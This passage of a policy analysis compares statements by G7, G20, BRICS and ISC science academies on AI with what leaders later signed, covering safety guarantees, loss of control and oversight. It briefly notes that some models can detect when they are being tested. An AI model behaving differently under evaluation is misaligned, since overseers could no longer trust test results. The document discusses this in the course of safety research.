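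The word "formal" is important here because it can be read in two ways. To a computer scientist, a formal guarantee is a mathematical proof, but in everyday English it could just be an official assurance. Japan's provisional translation, the G7 science academies' *人工知能と社会* (2024), uses 公的保証, a public or official guarantee. This may be a translator's mistake. But the Japanese council's president chaired the session and signed the statement, so the signatories may not all have understood the term in the same way.

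A mathematical guarantee requires an exact specification of what the system may not do, a model of the world in which it acts, and a proof that, within this model, the system stays inside its limits or its chance of leaving them is below a given threshold. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described this scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which appeared a month after the Rome meeting.

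Nobody can currently provide such a guarantee for the general behaviour of a large language model. Researchers can prove modest facts about much smaller networks, for example that slightly altering an image will not change the label a classifier gives it, but even these proofs quickly get harder as networks grow. For large models, nobody even knows how to write a requirement like "does not help anyone build a weapon" as a mathematical condition, because whether an answer helps depends on who reads it and what else they know. AI has made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software, but people can specify what that software should do. Developers of large models therefore rely on tests, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

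The demand for guarantees would have blocked every leading model released since if it had been taken literally and applied at once. The academies avoided this by writing that guarantees *will* be required as systems grow more capable. But the statement sets no threshold, so a developer can always reply that guarantees are not required yet.

People who defend mathematical guarantees have a good answer to part of this. They would have the large model design something simpler, such as a controller for an electricity grid, and supply a proof that the design is safe, rather than try to prove anything about the model itself. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would use the design only if it passed. Checking a proof doesn't take a very capable AI, even though finding one may, so people could use a system they don't trust. The approach suits software, chips and industrial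 controls. It does much less for a chatbot that gives advice or an agent that answers someone's email, because neither produces a finished design that could be checked in advance. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the world, so a grid that was proved safe may still fail if the engineers didn't account for sabotage.

Russell's other answer needs no new mathematics. If developers cannot show that their systems are safe, he argues, that is their problem, and society has no duty to lower the standard for them. Nobody would let a company run a nuclear power station without proof of safety just because the proof was difficult. Critics reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that it would also keep useful and probably harmless systems from the public. Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is about how dangerous the systems are. A ban until someone can show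 that a system is safe seems reasonable if the system could cause a catastrophe, but not if it only helps with homework.

The Japanese wording may be the more workable policy. A public authority certifies an airliner's design without a mathematical proof that it is safe, after the manufacturer has analysed what could fail and how often, tested the parts and the whole aircraft, and documented everything. Point 2 consists mostly of similar requirements. Governments could build such a system for AI now, although its certificates would give less assurance at first because AI regulators would lack the well-understood physics and decades of accident reports that aviation regulators use.

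### AI as a data question in 2025

When Canada hosted in 2025, the G7 science academies treated AI as part of a wider subject. Their statement *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) covers AI along with phones, smart meters, medical devices, cars and surveillance systems, on the grounds that they all collect or process data. The academies used "data security" to mean every concern they raised, from leaked medical records to systems that people cannot control. The term is very broad, since a stolen database and an AI system that resists correction have little in common except that both involve data.

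The academies based their account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence that about 100 experts led by Bengio had published that January. From it they listed deliberate misuse, loss of control, human rights violations, job losses and environmental damage. They acknowledged great uncertainty about the size and timing of the disruption, but saw a consensus that scientists, developers and policymakers were unprepared. The International AI Safety Report made no policy recommendations, by design, but the academies, citing the precautionary principle, called it crucial to invest in data security and in research on how to "harness and control advanced AI systems".

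This seems a sensible division of labour, since a few drafters with a four-page limit could hardly redo the work of 100 experts. But the 11 recommendations, as printed in the Royal Society of Canada's booklet, are mostly about data and who has power over it, and draw little on the report's findings about advanced AI. The academies said governments should not leave the management of new technologies to the companies that develop them, to markets, or to education that shifts all the responsibility onto individuals. Replacing names with codes often fails to protect people's privacy, so the academies wanted stronger methods such as differential privacy, which adds measured noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. They also asked for training against security mistakes, for backup systems, and for "data justice", meaning fairness in how organisations sort and treat people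 based on their data. They warned against using the protection of children or the elderly as an excuse for general surveillance.

The academies supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would give researchers from rich and poor countries access to computing power. They noted that watermarks, hidden patterns that mark content as AI-made, are easy to break, and asked governments to encourage other ways of tracing content. They also wanted regulators to hire their own experts, and wanted talks on regulation to include UNESCO, the Global South and "non-G7 economic and technological leaders", a group that almost certainly includes China.

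The advice on energy is less careful. The academies wrote that a ChatGPT query uses far more energy than a simple web search. That was a common claim at the time, but some estimates from early 2025 put a typical ChatGPT query at about 0.3 watt-hours, roughly what Google had reported for a search in 2009. The growth of data centres was a better reason for concern about energy use.

The safety content was even less visible in the academies' press releases, which did not mention that all seven had listed loss of control as a serious danger. The Académie des sciences' press release, *Sommet des académies du G7* (2025), covers data justice, disinformation, biased algorithms, environmental effects and digital literacy. Mark Walport, the Royal Society's foreign secretary, spoke of ethical use, equitable access and "managing potential risks".

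### The changing words on loss of control

The academies have become more explicit about loss of control, but what they ask governments to do about it has not kept up.

| Year | Closest wording | Context | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system can "drift away from its initial state" | Systems that keep learning in use; the example is bias | Monitoring of outputs |
| 2024 | "greater risks to human control" | Second of twelve points | Formal guarantees before deployment, then independent testing and monitoring |
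| 2025 | "loss of control" | Background section, in a list of risks | Research on controlling advanced AI; nothing specific in the eleven recommendations |

The 2019 wording barely concerns the weakening of human control. A recruitment program that slowly becomes more sexist has gone wrong, but its owner can still switch it off. The academies first treated weakening human control as a danger in its own right in 2024, and they attached their strictest remedy to it. In 2025 they used the usual term for the danger but dropped the remedy.

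The 2025 Ottawa statement copies the Rome statement's sentence on democratic oversight of open models almost word for word, but leaves out the words "all instances of", which had made the original so hard to enforce. It also omits the formal safety guarantees and the red lines. The new host and new drafters do not seem to explain these changes, since the drafters evidently had the Rome text in front of them. Where the 2025 statement mentions guarantees, it asks for ways of analysing data that come with "verifiable guarantees", to help companies comply with data rules. Computer scientists can already provide guarantees of that kind, including differential privacy, so perhaps the drafters preferred to ask for something feasible, though they did not explain the change.

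### No AI statement in 2026

The S7's subjects in 2026 were the Arctic, satellites and brain health. Françoise Baylis, president of the Royal Society of Canada (2026), called them "urgent and strategic", and Bettina Rockenbach, the Leopoldina's president, called them global challenges that need science and international coordination. Neither gave a reason for leaving AI out. Leopoldina (2025) had described the S7's subjects as scientific topics that are linked to the summit agenda and need a multilateral approach. That description doesn't explain the omission either, because AI needs a multilateral approach at least as much as brain health does.

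The change may not be significant. According to the National Academies' list, the S7 academies had already written about the brain in 2016 and the Arctic in 2018, and two years in a row is long for any subject. AI still appeared in 2026, as a tool for brain research.

The academies made firmer requests about satellites and brain health than they had ever made about AI. They asked for an international treaty to consolidate the rules for satellites, binding standards for removing dead ones from orbit, and estimates of how many objects an orbit can safely hold. They also asked the G7 to set up a permanent advisory council on brain health to guide policy, track progress and oversee ethics. They had proposed shared research facilities in their AI statements and suggested that new regulators might be needed, but they had never asked the G7 for an AI treaty or a standing body on AI risk.

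The US National Academy of Sciences will host the S7 in 2027, so it will take the lead in deciding whether AI returns.

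## Academy forums that include China, Russia and the Global South

The S20, the BRICS academies' forum and the ISC, unlike the S7, include academies from China, Russia and the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Each additional member makes it more likely that someone will object to a sentence in a joint text. New members also bring different priorities. An academy in a country with few computers suited to AI will probably ask for computers before it asks for rules on the most capable models. When a joint text omits a safety question, an outsider can't easily tell whether somebody blocked it or nobody raised it.

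### What the G20 academies signed in 2024

The Brazilian Academy of Sciences hosted the S20 in 2024 and proposed five themes: AI, the bioeconomy, energy, health and social justice. Each theme had a task force, and the one on AI covered ethics, social impact, regulation and knowledge sharing. The academies met in Rio de Janeiro in March to exchange views and again in July to settle the text. A brief from G20 Brasil describes the S20 as independent of governments. However, Academia Europaea's *Science for Global Transformation* reports that the Europe-wide academy took part at the request of the European Commission.

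The March meeting is useful evidence because participants did not yet have to agree on anything. The Brazilian Academy of Sciences (2026) reported that every G20 country sent representatives except Russia, Japan and South Korea, and that Japan and South Korea sent videos. Developing countries wanted investment in infrastructure and skills, so that AI would not increase the friction between rich and poor. Some participants feared a "digital colonialism", in which rich countries build AI systems mostly from their own data and the rest of the world suffers new kinds of discrimination and domination. They also worried about jobs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, including many in which it would make workers more productive. The Brazilian academy misreported this as an IMF statement that AI could eliminate 40% of jobs.

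CAS argued for cautious, human-centred AI. Francis-André Wollman, vice-president of the French academy, expected AI's carbon footprint to grow exponentially and suggested that countries consider global governance. Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei was concerned about AI in the arms industry.

In July the delegates spent two days on the wording. Helena Nader, who chaired the S20, said that the document had not been easy and had needed adjustments to get everyone's signature, according to Veja's *Grupo internacional de cientistas define recomendações para cúpula do G20*. The magazine did not report what the adjustments were, but the part on energy may be an example. In March the Saudi representative had criticised the complete elimination of fossil fuels. The approved text, as summarised in G20 Brasil's *Science 20 approves document for G20 leaders on social justice in science* (2024),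 includes a move towards phasing out coal, which Saudi Arabia does not export, and recommends carbon capture for fossil fuels in general.

### What only the chair's summary contains

In the signed communiqué, the academies recommended basing AI policy on shared ethical principles that protect innovation, job security and workers' rights. They wanted fair regulation and data standards that respect human values, and large scientific datasets that countries build and share together. They also recommended investing in computing and training, and asked the G20 to pursue intergovernmental frameworks to oversee AI that can operate beyond human control.

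Several points in S20 Brasil's longer chair's summary are missing from the communiqué:

- the alignment of systems that may become more capable than people
- global standards for developing safe AI
- intergovernmental *institutions* with regulatory powers, in addition to frameworks
- manipulation of public opinion, and misuse of AI that threatens democracy
- racial and other discrimination by algorithms
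- the danger that reliance on foreign technology and big corporations will weaken a developing country's security and its local businesses
- a warning against "overregulation and excessive legislation"

The communiqué left out the summary's warning against too much regulation as well as several arguments for regulation, so the omissions weren't limited to safety content. In the summary, that warning comes immediately before the call for global safety standards, which the communiqué also omits. A chair can put both in one paragraph and leave readers to reconcile them, but academy presidents who have to sign the text may like one and dislike the other.

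The communiqué kept the request for oversight of AI beyond human control, which is remarkable for a text that academies as different as CAS and the NAS had to approve. The hosts had written that G20 countries should "engage in discussions" to establish oversight, whereas the communiqué, as G20 Brasil summarised it, has them pursue it directly. But it drops the regulatory institutions. A framework is much easier to agree to, because it could be a treaty or just a yearly meeting, whereas an institution has a staff, a budget and possibly the power to say no.

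Three months earlier, the G7 academies had asked for formal safety guarantees from developers, but not for a new international body to oversee them. The wider group asked for the international body but not the guarantees. Who would be in charge of oversight probably explains part of the difference. The United States can regulate most of the leading Western developers under its own laws. Brazil and South Africa can't, so an international arrangement is their best chance of having a say.

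The S20 communiqué did not include the concern about weapons that the Lincei academy had raised in Rio. A month later, the Lincei hosted the G7 academies, whose statement included a paragraph on autonomous weapons. The size of the group may not fully explain the difference, since the Lincei had much more influence over the text as host.

Summaries of the communiqué gave less prominence to its request for oversight. Veja's list of the main recommendations mentions intergovernmental structures to supervise AI but leaves out the part about human control. The Australian Academy of Science's *Academy endorses S20 Communiqué 2024* (2024) includes only one recommendation on AI, the one on data infrastructure, computing and training, so anyone relying on that page would not know that the academy had endorsed anything about systems beyond human control.

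### Disaster technology in 2026

South Africa hosted the S20 in 2025, when the subject was climate change and the academies did not return to AI. The NAS hosted in 2026, and the academies wrote a statement about technology for natural disasters. According to Veja's *Academias de Ciências do G20 assinam documento conjunto para fortalecer prevenção*, the Brazilian academy and 19 others signed the statement, which was to reach governments before the leaders' summit in Miami in December.

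The academies discussed AI as one tool among many, alongside satellites, drones, early warning systems and digital twins (virtual copies of real places or structures). They pointed out that much of this technology is already in use, for example to forecast floods and detect wildfires. They put the direct and associated cost of disasters in 2025 at about $224 billion, and cited a UN estimate of more than $2.3 trillion a year when indirect losses and damage to ecosystems are included.

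The passage on human oversight begins with the principle that advanced technologies should "enhance rather than replace human expertise". IT-Online reported that the academies wanted people to check systems locally and evaluate them continuously, with transparency, accountability, cybersecurity and clear communication of uncertainty. They also asked for the correction of algorithmic biases that could harm regions with little data, according to JC's *IA pode ajudar a responder desastres naturais, dizem cientistas ao G20* (2026). This is good practical advice, because a flood model trained on rivers with a gauge every few kilometres may confidently predict low water in a valley with no gauges while the valley floods, and a local official who knows the river is the person most likely to notice.

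This kind of oversight protects people when a tool is wrong. In the 2024 communiqué, the academies were concerned about AI that operates beyond human control, which an official may notice but be unable to correct. Both texts call for oversight, but the local knowledge and authority to ignore the computer that an official needs when checking a flood forecast would not be enough to stop a highly capable system from acting against people's wishes.

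The S20 leaves data governance, safety, security, privacy and access to national authorities in a recommendation about sharing data, not as a considered view on who should control AI. The wording makes sense there because some of this data is sensitive. For example, a map of the bridges and power lines that would fail in an earthquake is useful to rescuers, but also to an enemy's air force. Academies from rival countries could hardly ask their governments to share such data without adding that each government decides what to release. Still, the S20 had asked for intergovernmental oversight two years earlier, and the new statement contains no similar request.

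The statement's subject explains the omission better than its timing does. Academies had already signed joint statements about disasters in 2012, 2016 and 2017, according to the National Academies' list, and a paragraph about AI models that attack computer systems would have looked out of place in another one. A series of AI security incidents became public only from July 2026, when work on the statement was already under way, but the academies were still changing the text after the first incidents. They listed disasters that struck while they were writing, including earthquakes in June and catastrophic floods in Nepal in August, as JC reported.

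### The BRICS academies and AI for development

The BRICS Academies of Sciences met in Rio de Janeiro in June 2025 and wrote the *Declaração do Fórum de Academias dos BRICS* (2025). Only one of its eight commitments mentions AI, along with industrial and farm robots, "unmanned systems" and digital health. The academies did not specify whether the unmanned systems were civilian. They wanted the Global South to produce new technologies and not just be a "passive consumer". They acknowledged that scientists in BRICS countries publish too little together, and promised to make their forum permanent.

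In 2026 India held the BRICS presidency, and INSA devoted the whole forum to AI for sustainable development. In June, INSA met online with academies from ten other countries to discuss a draft. Ambuj Sagar, a public policy scholar at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, presented it and highlighted how unequally AI capacity is distributed. The academies met in person at IIT Hyderabad on 22 and 23 July to finish the text.

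Asianet Newsable (2026), relaying an account from India's science ministry, listed what eight of the visiting academies asked for in June, but gave no specific requests from Brazil or Russia. The joint statement of the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) shows how far the forum adopted the requests.

| Academy | Request in June | Closest match in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| China (CAS) | Benchmarks of AI readiness, data sharing, open-source infrastructure, and evaluation of bias, reliability and fit with local conditions | Benchmarking of AI tools and better data frameworks, as tasks for a possible network; nothing on open source |
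| Egypt | Research capacity; AI for food, health, education, energy and climate | Food, health and climate are priority sectors; education and energy are not |
| Ethiopia | Cooperation in cybersecurity and digital safety | Cybersecurity, as something countries strengthen at home |
| Indonesia | AI for disaster management and agriculture | Both are priority sectors |
| Vietnam | Joint task forces and shared digital public infrastructure | Joint research programmes and "collaborative platforms" |
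| Nigeria | AI for scientific innovation and governance | Joint research; AI platforms that support decision-making |
| South Africa | Open-source models; attention to costs and social science | Nothing on open source or social science |
| Belarus | Responsible use of AI in healthcare and cybersecurity | Risk-based governance of AI in healthcare |

CAS's request for shared evaluation is the closest any of them came to a proposal on AI safety. Several countries could run the same tests on the same system. An AI that reads chest scans might do well on patients in Shanghai and badly in Addis Ababa, where people have different diseases and hospitals have older scanners. A common test would reveal this before anyone relied on the AI. Countries could test in a similar way whether a model helps people build weapons or resists correction, though the ministry's account doesn't indicate that CAS proposed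 this. CAS's idea appears in the joint statement only as a few words about benchmarking, in a sentence that begins with "One possible mechanism".

The statement lists five priority sectors: advanced materials and manufacturing, healthcare, climate and the environment, agriculture, and disaster management. The academies noted that some member countries already use AI to screen for tuberculosis and examine retinas. They recommended climate models that combine neural networks with the equations of physics, and machine learning that turns coarse global forecasts into local ones, which would help places with few weather stations. They also cautioned that climate predictions need checking against observations and that AI should not replace farm advisers or civil defence. They were too optimistic about earthquakes, expecting AI to improve predictions by finding anomalies that people can't see. AI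 is good at detecting faint tremors in recordings, but that is far from predicting when a big earthquake will come.

The academies wrote twice that rules for AI need to take account of each country's particularities. They also wanted cooperation to "protect sovereign interests". The text doesn't mention loss of control, deliberate misuse or military AI. The academies' main complaint about the most capable systems is that a few countries and companies have them.

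Thirteen academies endorsed the statement unanimously. Eight are from BRICS member countries (Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and five from partner countries (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam). Iran and the United Arab Emirates are also members, but no academy from either is listed. The official signing was planned for a meeting of BRICS science ministers in August (Saxena, 2026, *BRICS Science Forum 2026 Ends at IIT Hyderabad, AI Takes Centre Stage*). The G7 academies, by contrast, sign their statements before giving them to governments.

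### The Beijing Declaration of the International Science Council

The ISC is the largest of the three groups, with more than 250 member organisations. Its members met in Beijing in October 2026, and the meeting produced a Beijing Declaration on science after 2030. The ISC was the official host. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), CAS, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Beijing city government co-organised the meeting, according to IT之家's *《北京科学宣言》发布，形成面向 2030 年后全球科学发展共同主张* (2026). About 1,230 people from 88 countries and regions attended.

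It is less clear who endorsed the text. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Zhu Yongguan, an ISC vice-president and a member of CAS, presented it at the opening ceremony on 19 October. The site named no signatories and mentioned no vote. *ISC Midterm Meeting/Beijing Science Dialogue* (2025), the International Science Council's call for suggestions from members, had listed the declaration for the closing ceremony on 21 October, after a day of symposia and three plenary sessions. Because it was presented at the opening instead, a symposium on AI and global governance planned for 20 October came too late to affect it. The members' closed business meeting was to start two days after the symposium.

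Members may well have contributed earlier, since the ISC had invited them to form working groups and write papers for the plenary sessions. They could also have approved the declaration by correspondence. But without a list of signatories or a recorded vote, it is safer to treat the declaration as the organisers' text than to assume that the ISC's member academies agreed to it.

The Chinese state was closely involved. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, received foreign participants on 21 October, according to Xinhua's *Çin Başbakan Yardımcısı Ding, Pekin'de 2026 bilim toplantısı temsilcileriyle görüştü* (2026). CAST also gave the ISC extra support in 2025, as did a Canadian public research funder and others, but most of the ISC's money comes from membership fees, according to the ISC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Such involvement is not unusual.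 The ISC and a government ministry in Oman together convened the event that led to the ISC's previous declaration, according to *The Muscat Declaration on Global Science* (2025).

The Beijing Declaration deals with science as a global public good, responsible AI, and trust between science and society. According to IT之家, the organisers called for an open and inclusive system of science that uses responsible AI to tackle global challenges. This call presents AI mainly as a way to address problems such as climate change and disease. IT之家's account doesn't explain what makes AI responsible, or whether AI is itself one of the challenges. Few scientists would object to a call for openness and responsibility, so it suits an audience from 88 countries.

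### Priorities or consensus?

These texts may contain so little about the dangers of very capable AI because the academies care more about access and development. Or some academies may worry about the dangers, but the need for agreement keeps the subject out.

Good evidence supports the first explanation for the BRICS statement. In June the academies could ask for what they wanted, and none of the reported requests concerned loss of control or military AI, so there was no reported proposal on either topic for other academies to veto. Ethiopia and Belarus came closest to raising misuse when they mentioned cybersecurity. Chinese scientific societies also put fairness first when they write without foreign partners. Sixteen societies affiliated with CAST called in April 2026 for an open, fair and inclusive system of AI governance, though they also described security as imperative, according to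 Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026).

The June requests are imperfect evidence because they come from a short summary by the host country's government. The academies were also responding to a draft on a theme India had already set. Anyone who wanted to discuss loss of control would have had to change the subject, which most people would consider impolite at a meeting hosted by someone else.

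Other events show that China's scientists and officials are willing to discuss the dangers of AI. Shortly before the BRICS academies worked on their statement, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a CAS member, signed a declaration in London with Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their meeting dealt with preventing large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In mid-July, China hosted a large AI conference in Shanghai. The chair's statement highlighted the risks of frontier models and called for better monitoring and early warning, according to KBC's *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (2026). The Hyderabad meeting opened the following week, and CAS endorsed a text that did not mention AI-enabled attacks, the risks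 of frontier models, or monitoring and early warning.

Yao signed as an individual, and a chair's statement does not need every participant's approval. People evidently find it easier to name such risks when they don't need a dozen academies to agree. But neither case shows that CAS tried to raise these risks among the BRICS academies and failed.

According to Asianet Newsable, the academies reached a consensus in June on shared computing infrastructure. The July joint statement instead has countries strengthen their own computing infrastructure, along with cybersecurity and energy-efficient data centres. Shared computing was what poorer members would have gained from most, so a preference for development alone cannot explain why the academies dropped it. The process of reaching agreement seems to remove whatever would oblige a country to give up something valuable or let foreigners into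 its affairs. That would rule out sharing expensive computers and creating international regulators with real powers, but not an offer to study crop yields together.

This would also explain why the S20 kept the framework in 2024 but not the regulatory institutions. The effect on safety is serious because many of the stronger proposals for controlling advanced AI involve inspections, shared test results or limits that apply across borders.

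Academies can agree on things that their governments dispute. Mail & Guardian's *Urgent call from global scientists* (2025) reported that the American and Russian academies both endorsed the S20's 2025 statement that human activity is the main cause of recent climate change. That same year, the American government announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. But climate scientists had decades of measurements and had largely settled the question, while AI researchers still disagree about how likely it is that humans will lose control of AI and how soon that could happen. An academy that objects to a sentence about this risk can therefore give a scientific reason, even if its real reason is political, and the other academies don't have settled evidence to support insisting on the sentence.

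## Whether governments take up what academies say

Academies write to the G7, G20 and BRICS governments to influence what those governments do. The InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024) is the only published study that systematically compares the academies' statements with what the leaders then signed. It covers 2013 to 2023, so it misses the academies' most detailed advice on AI. The only way to look for an effect of the later statements is to compare them with the leaders' text from the same year.

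### Eleven years of academy and summit documents

Ben Bleasdale, a consultant, did the analysis for the IAP. He collected 46 documents from the academies and 76 from the leaders of the G7 (the G8 until Russia's suspension in 2014) and the G20, and sorted their contents by hand into 42 themes, such as oceans, ageing and open access to research. He classed a theme as major if it was a headline topic or a focus of recommendations, and minor if it came up only as background or an example. He charted each theme by year, with one row for academies and one for leaders.

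Bleasdale saw four patterns in the charts. On many themes, including climate change and food, both groups wrote year after year. On some, the academies wrote first. They covered biodiversity in 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2018, and the leaders covered it every year from 2020. A third set of themes got attention from the academies but hardly any from the leaders. The academies gave brain research a major place in 2016 and 2017, for example, and the leaders gave it one minor mention. On others, including economic growth, intellectual property and AI, the leaders wrote earlier or much more than the academies.

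The academies' apparent influence in the biodiversity chart has another possible explanation. Governments were due to agree new global targets for nature at a UN conference in 2020, which the pandemic then delayed, so leaders had a reason to take up the subject that year whatever the academies had written.

### Governments wrote about AI first

Leaders mentioned AI every year from 2016 to 2023, and academies did so every year from 2018 to 2023. The IAP suggests that governments reacted faster to the wider public debate, or that AI was developing unusually quickly. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits from the University of Toronto, says the leaders first gave AI major attention at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, where they made 24 commitments on it. The G7 academies signed their first statement devoted to AI in March 2019.

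Governments also warned about loss of control before the academies did. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Every G7 government signed it, and so did China, India and Brazil. The G7 academies first warned about the subject five months later, and the G20 academies asked for oversight three months after that. Individual scientists, including some academy members, had been warning about the problem for years, but the academies as institutions were slow to do so.

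The IAP advises academies to write early on subjects like this, while scientists are still forming a consensus, and to say openly that none exists yet. That seems right for AI, because an academy that waits for agreement may have nothing to say until after governments have decided.

The study also found that security came up often in the leaders' documents but rarely in the academies'. The IAP thinks governments may get security advice elsewhere, or that academies may deliberately avoid the subject. This matters for AI because governments treat many of the worst risks of advanced AI, such as attacks on computer systems or help with weapons, as security problems. The academies may therefore have the least practice advising on the most serious risks. They can still address security, as the G7 academies did when they wrote about nuclear arms control in 2024, the year after the study's period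 ends.

### What the study can and cannot show

Bleasdale's charts show that two groups wrote about the same subject, and in which order, but not that one persuaded the other. He acknowledges this, noting that he tested only for correlation, used only published documents and interviewed nobody.

Several features of the design make even the correlation hard to interpret. He merged the G7 with the G20 because their members and problems overlap, so a statement by the G7 academies can count as coming before a G20 declaration even though the G20 never received it. The themes are also so broad that leaders who expected AI to raise growth and academies that feared it might escape control would both be counted under AI. And with 76 documents, many of them long, the leaders were likely to mention most large subjects eventually.

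A more serious problem is that academies choose their subjects partly to suit the summit. Beate Wagner of the Global Young Academy made this point about the S20 at the study's launch, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Insights into S7/S20 Agenda Setting and Policy Influence*. If a host academy picks oceans because its government plans to discuss them, the two texts will match, and the academy will seem to have influenced the government even if it didn't.

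The IAP, the academies' own network, makes bolder claims in its summaries than Bleasdale makes in the analysis. The preface describes academies and governments as clearly "well-aligned" on priorities. The account of the launch goes further and treats academies often having written before governments did as a sign of their impact, an inference that Bleasdale's method rules out.

The IAP also argues that officials may have considered an academy's advice in private, or taken it up later, even if a declaration omits it. This is plausible, since a summit text leaves out most of what the negotiators discussed. But accepting this argument means that a declaration's text is weak evidence about influence, even when it matches an academy's recommendation. Only drafts, minutes or interviews could show what happened in private, and the study used none of them.

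Comparing specific requests is a stricter test of influence than comparing themes. Shared wording is weak evidence, because ministries, companies and the UN all use phrases like "human-centric AI". An unusual request would be better evidence if it appeared first in the academies' text and later in the leaders'. It would be stronger evidence still if the leaders' draft changed after the academies delivered their advice.

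### The G7 academies and the Apulia summit

The G7 science academies presented their twelve points on AI in Rome in April 2024. Two months later the G7 leaders met in Apulia and published a communiqué with a chapter on AI, science and technology. The table compares that chapter with six of the academies' main requests.

| Asked for | Adopted, at least in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Formal safety guarantees before deployment, then independent monitoring | A framework for companies to report on how they follow a voluntary code | The guarantees, and any condition for release |
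| Democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful models openly | Nothing | The whole request |
| Red lines, with the burden of proof on developers | Nothing | The whole request |
| A fair share of the benefits as AI changes jobs | An action plan on AI at work | Incentives for AI that meets unmet needs |
| Wider access to computing, and research hubs shared between governments | An aim to make AI and advanced computing available to partner countries | The shared research hubs |
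| Quick action on autonomous weapons | Support for existing declarations on responsible military AI | Limits on the weapons themselves |

The academies' requests that did not appear in the G7 communiqué were the unusual ones. Few others were asking the G7 for formal guarantees or a reversed burden of proof, so including either would have been good evidence of the academies' influence.

The measures the leaders did adopt are better explained by influences other than the academies' advice. The academies cited the leaders' voluntary code in their opening paragraph, so on this point the leaders influenced the academies. Italy had made AI a top priority when it took over the G7 presidency in January 2024 (Maremonti, 2024, *The G7 and AI Governance*). The leaders also promised closer work between their national AI institutes, and wrote that they were building on the AI summit in Seoul that May,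 where governments had already agreed to connect these institutes. The promise was therefore probably not a response to the academies' request for independent monitoring.

The summit's summary, published by the G7 Research Group, did credit one outsider. Prime minister Giorgia Meloni had invited Pope Francis to the session on AI, and the summary says his contribution "enriched and steered the discussion". He told the leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, but they set no limits on autonomous weapons in the AI chapter, so public thanks are not proof of influence either.

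The contents of a communiqué matter because G7 members tend to keep the promises in it. The G7 Research Group's *Digital Economy* assessed the leaders' promise that AI would foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. It put compliance at 94%, with full marks for every member except France. That promise is vague enough to be hard to break, though. Requiring safety guarantees would have been much harder, which is probably one reason the leaders did not promise to do so.

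In 2025 the academies and the leaders moved further apart. The academies warned of loss of control, while the G7 (2025) leaders promised in a statement on AI for prosperity to "power AI now and into the future" and to use it to make public services more efficient. Science|Business' *There will be a new push to use AI* contrasted the statement's upbeat tone with the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in late 2023, and described a shift, particularly in the EU, from safety towards growth and savings. Any influence the academies had on the leaders that year was too weak to outweigh concerns about a sluggish economy.

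### The G20 academies and the Rio summit

The Brazilian Academy of Sciences formally presented the S20 communiqué to Brazil's G20 presidency on 30 July 2024, according to idw (2024), a German science news service. It went to the Brazilian sherpa, Maurício Lyrio, and to Tatiana Rosito, who coordinated the G20's finance talks. ANPAD's *S20 Brazil 2024 releases Official Communication focused on Agenda 2030* (2024) said the recommendations "may eventually be forwarded" to the leaders. The declaration that G20 leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro that November has three paragraphs on AI and a few remarks about it elsewhere (G20, 2024).

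| Asked for | Adopted, at least in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Job security and workers' rights | Support for guidelines on AI at work; consultation with workers | Job security in the AI paragraphs |
| Fair regulation and data standards for all countries | A "pro-innovation" approach that limits risks; more talks on governance | Common data standards |
| Large shared scientific datasets | General support for open science and data flows across borders | The datasets |
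| Investment in computing and training, and regional research centres that share AI equipment | Help for developing countries to build their capacity | The regional centres |
| Intergovernmental oversight of AI that may exceed human control | "Appropriate human oversight", as one item in a list | The intergovernmental oversight, and the danger itself |

Much of the main AI paragraph repeats, nearly word for word, what the G20 leaders signed in New Delhi in September 2023, ten months before the academies finished their communiqué. The earlier text already had the list of principles, including "appropriate human oversight", and the promise of further discussions on international governance. The result may therefore be less of an improvement on Apulia for the academies than the table suggests, even though most rows have something in the middle column.

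The changes since New Delhi aren't evidence of the academies' influence either. The leaders wrote "responsible" AI in 2023 and "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2024. Those adjectives were in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution from March 2024. They also appear in C20, L20, T20 and W20's *São Luís Declaration* (2024), a joint text on AI from the G20's groups for civil society, trade unions, think tanks and women. Governments also had their own discussions to draw on. The G20 (2024) ministers for the digital economy met in Maceió in September, two months before the Rio summit, and discussed AI for development and the reduction of inequality.

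Blanchet (2024), in *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Brazilian presidency's website, argues that engagement groups directly influenced the Rio declaration. He singles out the L20, the trade unions' group, and writes that proposals for guidelines on AI at work ended up in the text. He doesn't mention the S20. His evidence, too, is mostly that the declaration matches what the groups requested, but his case is stronger than the academies' would be, because workplace guidelines are a specific request and unions are the obvious groups to make it.

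Helena Nader gave her talk on the S20's recommendations three days after the summit ended. Her slides have an asterisk beside the bioeconomy recommendations, with a note citing as a result the bioeconomy principles that G20 members had agreed in September. The AI recommendations have no such note. The leaders praised the contribution of engagement groups in general but did not name any of them.

### The BRICS academies and the New Delhi Declaration

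The BRICS leaders adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, seven weeks after the academies finished their text in Hyderabad. The Tribune (2026) described the declaration's passages on AI field by field. The table compares that account with the priorities of the BRICS Science Academies Forum.

| Asked for | Adopted, at least in part | Absent from The Tribune's account |
|---|---|---|
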